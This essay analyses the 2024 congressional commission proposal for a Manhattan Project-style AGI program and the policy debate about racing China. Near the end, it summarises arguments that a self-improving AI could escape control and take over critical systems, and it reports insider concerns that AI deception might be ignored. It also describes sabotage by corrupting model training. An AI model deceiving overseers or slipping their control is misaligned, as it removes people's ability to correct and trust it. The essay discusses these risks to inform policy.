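Axios reported in February 2025 that Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill and that work on specific legislation would probably pick up later. Some members liked the general idea. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, called for a Manhattan Project-like effort on AI in a speech quoted by Foreign Policy. The phrase was common by then, so she may not have gotten it from the Commission.

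By the end of 2025 Congress had not created or funded a program to acquire AGI. It took a much smaller step in that year's defense authorization act, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and advise on policy. It is unclear whether any member of Congress has since introduced a bill closer to what the Commission wanted.

Kuiken told Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, that the Commission was "way ahead of the curve on that conversation". Schneider replied that the recommendation had been right but unnecessary, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job. The evidence supports Kuiken's fairly modest claim better than it would support a claim that the recommendation changed policy.

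### The 2025 and 2026 reports

Price chaired the Commission in the 2025 cycle, and all twelve members again approved the report, according to USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Helberg was no longer a member. This time the Commission called for a big national effort on quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the Commission saw leadership in quantum technology and AI as the key to controlling the encryption of the digital economy.

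The public record may be incomplete, because the second of the 2025 recommendations is classified and its public description mentions only "U.S.-China Advanced Technology Competition". Schneider jokingly asked Kuiken to blink twice if it was another Manhattan Project, and Kuiken referred him to the classified annex. But Kuiken called the AGI program the previous year's top recommendation, which suggests that the Commission had at least stopped making the request in public.

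Schriver and Kuiken, both supporters of the idea, held the top two posts in 2026, but Radio Free Asia's summary of that year's 30 recommendations does not mention an AGI program. The closest item is a proposed "American Data Initiative", which would coordinate how federal agencies manage their data and keep track of what they have. The summary doesn't cover every recommendation, so an AGI program could be among the others. But the prominent AI proposals, on Chinese open-weight models and chip exports, would restrict trade with China and would not fund AGI development.

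The Commission may return to the subject. It labeled its 2026 chapter on Chinese AI "Part One".

### The Genesis Mission

The government program most like a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission's recommendation. He put the Energy Department in charge, whose national laboratories grew out of the original Manhattan Project. The order compares the mission to that project in urgency and ambition.

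The mission is meant to speed up science. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. A materials scientist might have an agent propose new alloys, simulate them on a government supercomputer and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory.

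That is almost the reverse of the Commission's plan. The Genesis Mission has the government laboratories and lead agency that the recommendation lacked, but not the goal of acquiring AGI. The order itself provides no new money and depends on what Congress appropriates. It doesn't mention the Commission, and officials could easily have drawn the Manhattan Project comparison from their department's own history.

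### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026. The task force is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

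Although the name recalls the Commission's proposal, it doesn't mean that the group will build anything smarter than people, because Trump has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence". The Associated Press described a coordinating body and did not mention the Commission or report any budget or contracts for AI companies. A week earlier, Trump had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would largely police itself.

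## The arguments for and against a government race to AGI

The commissioners never set out a formal argument for an AGI program. Their interviews and the recommendation itself suggest one with five premises:

1. AGI is within reach.
2. Whoever gets it first gains a lasting advantage.
3. China is racing for it, or may surprise the United States by getting there.
4. A state-funded program would get the US there first.
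5. The dangers of racing are smaller than the dangers of losing.

Even a small chance that China gets AGI first could justify a government program to build it, if losing the race would be disastrous enough. But the program would be a mistake if it couldn't win or was more dangerous than losing, however serious the threat from China seemed.

### Is AGI within reach?

In *Laughable Madness* (2024), the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson argued that money could not force AGI into existence, because nobody has an adequate theory of intelligence. When the Manhattan Project began, scientists had already worked out and tested the theory of nuclear energy, and the government paid to turn it into a bomb. Thórisson compared AI developers to the alchemists of the 1100s, who had tools but no idea what matter was made of, and so could not have known that their search for gold was hopeless. He predicted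 that a huge AGI program would produce a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI, which its managers would pass off as success by redefining their terms.

As a forecast, this has held up poorly. Insiders told Gladstone AI, the company behind *America's Superintelligence Project*, that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025. That summer, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that by September 2026 Americans were treating every big math problem solved as a possible sign that AGI was close. Developers made this progress with a great deal of money and the kind of neural networks that Thórisson called theory-free. Similarly, engineers built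 steam engines for about a century before physicists had a proper theory of heat.

AGI has to match people at everything, though. Success in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, is weaker evidence of ability in work that is harder to judge.

Thórisson also has a point about planning. A physicist in 1943 could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, but no theory gives the amount of computing power needed for AGI. The official in charge of a $30 billion program would have no good way of knowing whether the budget was twice what the program needed or a tenth of it.

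### How long would a lead last?

The usual argument that a lead would last is that AI will take over AI research. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that people at the top labs described a plan to build agents that can do research, use them to build better agents, and repeat. A small lead could then become a big one. Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind when an American lab's research speeds up fivefold. By the time the Chinese lab reaches the same point, the American lab will have made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old pace.

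A seven-month lead is realistic. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. But the example simply assumes the fivefold speedup, and it also assumes that the Chinese lab can't copy the American lab's work. Soviet spies helped shorten the US monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years.

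It is also unclear how much power a technical lead would bring. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that superintelligence would let China destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities, but Sheehan said that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, so the country that applies it most widely would gain the most. They credit this view of national power to Jeffrey Ding, who had testified at the Commission's 2019 hearing. A country with slightly worse models could still gain more than its rivals if its factories and hospitals used them better.

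A lead can be valuable without being permanent. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, argues that a large American lead by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous", partly because it would help the US engage Chinese experts on AI safety. The company has a commercial interest in American leadership, but the claim is reasonable. Kuiken's warning that whoever comes second will face a "perpetual" disadvantage is a much stronger claim, and there is little evidence for it.

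### Is China racing?

Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the Commission's 2024 report and found none. The report, which is nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 AI plan did aim for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely pointed out that its target for the size of the industry was only a little above an ordinary market forecast. To him, this looked like normal industrial policy.

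He also found basic errors in the report. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and confused ChatGPT with the models behind it. It called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It said generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", apparently a garbled paraphrase of a definition from the consulting firm McKinsey.

Lovely compared all this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the US had dozens.

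One reader objected that Lovely's evidence was weak, since a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after most people who follow AI had changed their minds about it. The reader also thought the technical errors were irrelevant, since someone can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that he had cited newer sources too, and that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing.

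Both have a point. The errors suggest careless technical review, which is embarrassing in a report whose top recommendation is about AI, but they aren't evidence about China either way. The missing evidence is more serious, because the Commission's job is to study China and it had a staff, hearings and classified briefings to draw on. It might have had secret evidence that it couldn't print, but then Helberg could not expect the public to take his word for it.

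#### The argument from surprise

Kuiken wants the US to assume that it could be surprised at any time, so his case doesn't depend on proof that China is racing. After DeepSeek's success he told an audience, according to The Washington Times, that China was doing better than Americans thought and that "their best is behind the curtain". He also said in an interview with The Washington Times (2025) that export controls push Chinese engineers toward "alternative pathways and novel solutions" that less constrained American labs might not look for.

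DeepSeek is a weaker example than it first seemed. In testimony to Congress in April 2025, Fist called the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, "technically misleading". DeepSeek's most impressive work matched American models from about eight months earlier and relied heavily on American technology. It showed that China was still behind, but by less than many people had believed.

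A very large Chinese project might also be hard to hide. The experts Gladstone AI consulted all agreed that an American superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal from China, and American satellites can presumably spot huge data centers in China. A new training method would be much easier to keep secret, so Kuiken's worry is most plausible for breakthroughs that need little computing power. But assuming that the worst is hidden can justify a program of any size, and no evidence from China could count against that assumption.

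#### What Chinese developers want

Research from 2026 gives a better picture of China's AI strategy than either side had in 2024. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, emphasizes domestic use that officials can monitor and steer, while Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, emphasizes cheap open-weight models for export. The Chinese effort that Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like" is the drive to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

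Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, also names AGI as its goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He said the firms see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans.

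Chinese researchers may also mean something different by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that they tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans imagine sudden, explosive progress in software.

Some evidence indicates that the Chinese state is more interested in AGI than Chan suggests. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reads an early speech by Xi Jinping on AI as a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions", although Xi never used the term. Gladstone AI points to a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate, and to reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. But a government would also want data centers for factories and hospitals, and a company might guard its secrets whether or not it was building AGI.

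The clearest difference is in spending. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. By late 2026, it was fair to say that several Chinese labs were pursuing AGI with far less computing power than their American rivals. Helberg's broader claim about China still lacked good support.

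### Would a government program get there first?

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president, also called for "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project to win the AGI competition with China.

The proposed budget is a problem because, even at Kuiken's upper estimate, it would be small compared with what American companies already spend on AI. The program could therefore make a difference only by funding something they neglect.

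#### Security before speed

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI think security is being neglected. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. US agencies can't legally spy on American companies in the same way, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough in California before the Pentagon did.

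*America's Superintelligence Project* describes how the US could lose a race it seemed to be winning:

1. An American lab gets close to superintelligence.
2. Chinese intelligence notices and steals what it needs to copy the work.
3. It sabotages the American lab, probably in a way that looks like an accident.
4. Chinese companies finish the job.

They propose securing the labs and actively delaying China's progress, and pushing on toward superintelligence only after the work is secure. Until then, they argue, the US has no real lead, and faster American research helps China at least as much as it helps the US. On this view, the Commission's plan to speed up purchasing would be the wrong first step, because security should come first.

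The paper also argues against having the government run the project day to day. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists consulted for it, including some inside the government, thought the government would do the job badly because AI moves too fast. The paper favors a partnership in which companies build the system and officials supervise its security, control and chain of command, probably under the Energy Department.

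The claim about espionage is difficult to check because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the public version has long redactions. Gladstone AI also consults for the US government on AI security, as noted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, so it could benefit from more spending on the problem. But the company cites public cases of theft, including that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Saying "all" the labs may be too strong, but it would be surprising if China weren't trying to spy on them.

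#### Sabotage and escalation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would try to stop a Manhattan Project for AGI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had made almost the opposite recommendation two months earlier.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an American project would give China a strong reason to act against it before it was finished. If the project succeeded, the United States might dominate China permanently. If the Americans lost control of their system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China would know what to target, because the data centers would be too big to hide. It could begin by spying and secretly corrupting the model's training, then move on to cyberattacks or even physical strikes. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI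 Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The more decisive supporters of a race say AGI will be, the more reason they give China to attack the project. A program to build a merely useful technology would be much safer from sabotage but much harder to justify as an emergency.

Physical sabotage of data centers may work better than cyberattacks. One reader of Hendrycks's post on the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of large data center sites. After touring a data center with former special forces operators, the Harris brothers reported that a $20,000 to $30,000 physical attack could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. They added that simple, cheap changes could block the lowest-cost attacks.

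They also thought sabotage was just as likely if private companies did the work. That weakens the argument against a government program specifically, although an official race for superiority would leave Beijing less doubt about American intentions.

#### The Apollo alternative

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, a former chief AI officer at the Defense Department, want a national AGI program modeled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They point to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but which the public still associates with the bomb.

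Their program would be public and civilian. It would fund safety research and technical approaches that companies ignore, build a national data infrastructure, and expand the energy supply. It would also help ordinary businesses adopt AI, through something like the agricultural extension offices that advise farmers. Diplomats would present the effort as peaceful science, hoping to avoid a militarized race with China.

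They doubt that the US would win such a race anyway. Training bigger models takes huge amounts of electricity, and China is very good at building power plants. Chan's figures support them on energy, showing that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But Chan thinks the US would have the decisive advantage in a pure race for AGI because it has a much larger supply of advanced chips. Whether electricity or chips matter more probably depends on how quickly American utilities can connect new data centers.

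The Commission's text didn't ask for secrecy, so the argument against secrecy applies more to the original Manhattan Project than to the Commission's proposal. That argument also conflicts with Gladstone AI's advice. Chessen and Martell expect attempts to keep AGI knowledge secret to fail and hold back American research, while the Harris brothers think that leaving it unprotected gives it to China. A compromise would be to publish safety research and guard the models, though the line between the two isn't always clear.

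Apollo was also a race, and an expensive one. Chessen and Martell estimate that each historical program cost about 0.4 percent of the economy per year, or $100 billion today. Kuiken's entire program would cost less than a third of that annual amount.

### Is racing safer than losing?

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks from technology, thinks that nobody would win. The day after the Commission's report came out, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called an AGI race "a suicide race". His argument goes roughly like this:

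1. A system better than people at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very fast.
2. Nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it human goals.
3. Competitors in a race would have no time to solve that problem and every incentive to hand decisions to the AI.
4. The result would be an uncontrollable intelligence, possibly in charge of nuclear and financial systems.
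5. The country that built it would therefore lose its security along with everyone else.

He would rather the US build "Tool AI", systems that strengthen science, industry and defense but lack the general abilities that make AGI hard to control.

The first step may be too quick, since even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Tegmark also overstates his support when he appeals to scientific consensus. As he notes, the heads of the leading AI companies warned of extinction, but they kept building, so they presumably think the risk is manageable. He also accuses the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but the recommendation doesn't discuss control.

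His point about racing is stronger, and Gladstone AI, which wants the US to win, found evidence for it. Many of the lab insiders it interviewed didn't think their bosses would act on signs that an AI was deceiving them, especially under heavy pressure to release new capabilities. The Harris brothers say there is a strong temptation to apply a superficial fix and release the model quickly when someone flags a dangerous capability.

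#### The commissioners' answers

One of Kuiken and Schriver's three main answers to worries like these is that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. Asked about loss of control, Kuiken told Axios that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". CNAS (2026) offers some support, arguing that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from a party-state that tolerates no independent centers of power.

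This is a good answer to people who see no difference between the two governments. It doesn't answer Tegmark, who expects the AI to obey neither. It also assumes that American democracy would survive the program. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* questions this, and the Harris brothers warn that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence could have more power than any leader in history. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project under direct government control. The Commission's recommendation includes none, although Congress could have added some.

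The second answer is that the country can deal with the risks as they arise. That could work if the dangers appear gradually and developers have time to fix them. Gladstone AI wants a long lead partly because it would provide some of that time. But a seven-month lead allows a pause of at most seven months, and less if a rival has stolen the latest model.

Finally, Kuiken argues that a race is already on. He told the CNAS audience that people in Washington always worry about setting off "a nuclear arms race", but that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space". Schriver told Axios he would be more concerned if the US were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. This answers the objection that an American program would start a race, but not the objection that it would make the race worse. Companies were doing most of the racing, and an official American project could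 persuade the Chinese government to join in earnest.

In October 2026, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the leaders of the major AI developers were calling for a slowdown and government regulation. It would be odd for Congress to pay these companies to go faster while their leaders were asking for the reverse. But slowing down alone is harder than calling for a slowdown. Although Sheehan has doubts about decisive advantage, he thinks the US and China face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each may keep going because it expects the other to.

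Baird wants agreements with China, which she thinks has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. No national security professional who spoke to the Harris brothers took cooperation seriously, because they didn't trust China to keep its word. The brothers thought chips with tamper-proof monitoring might get around this by letting each side check what the other was training, but in April 2025 they thought such chips were still years away.
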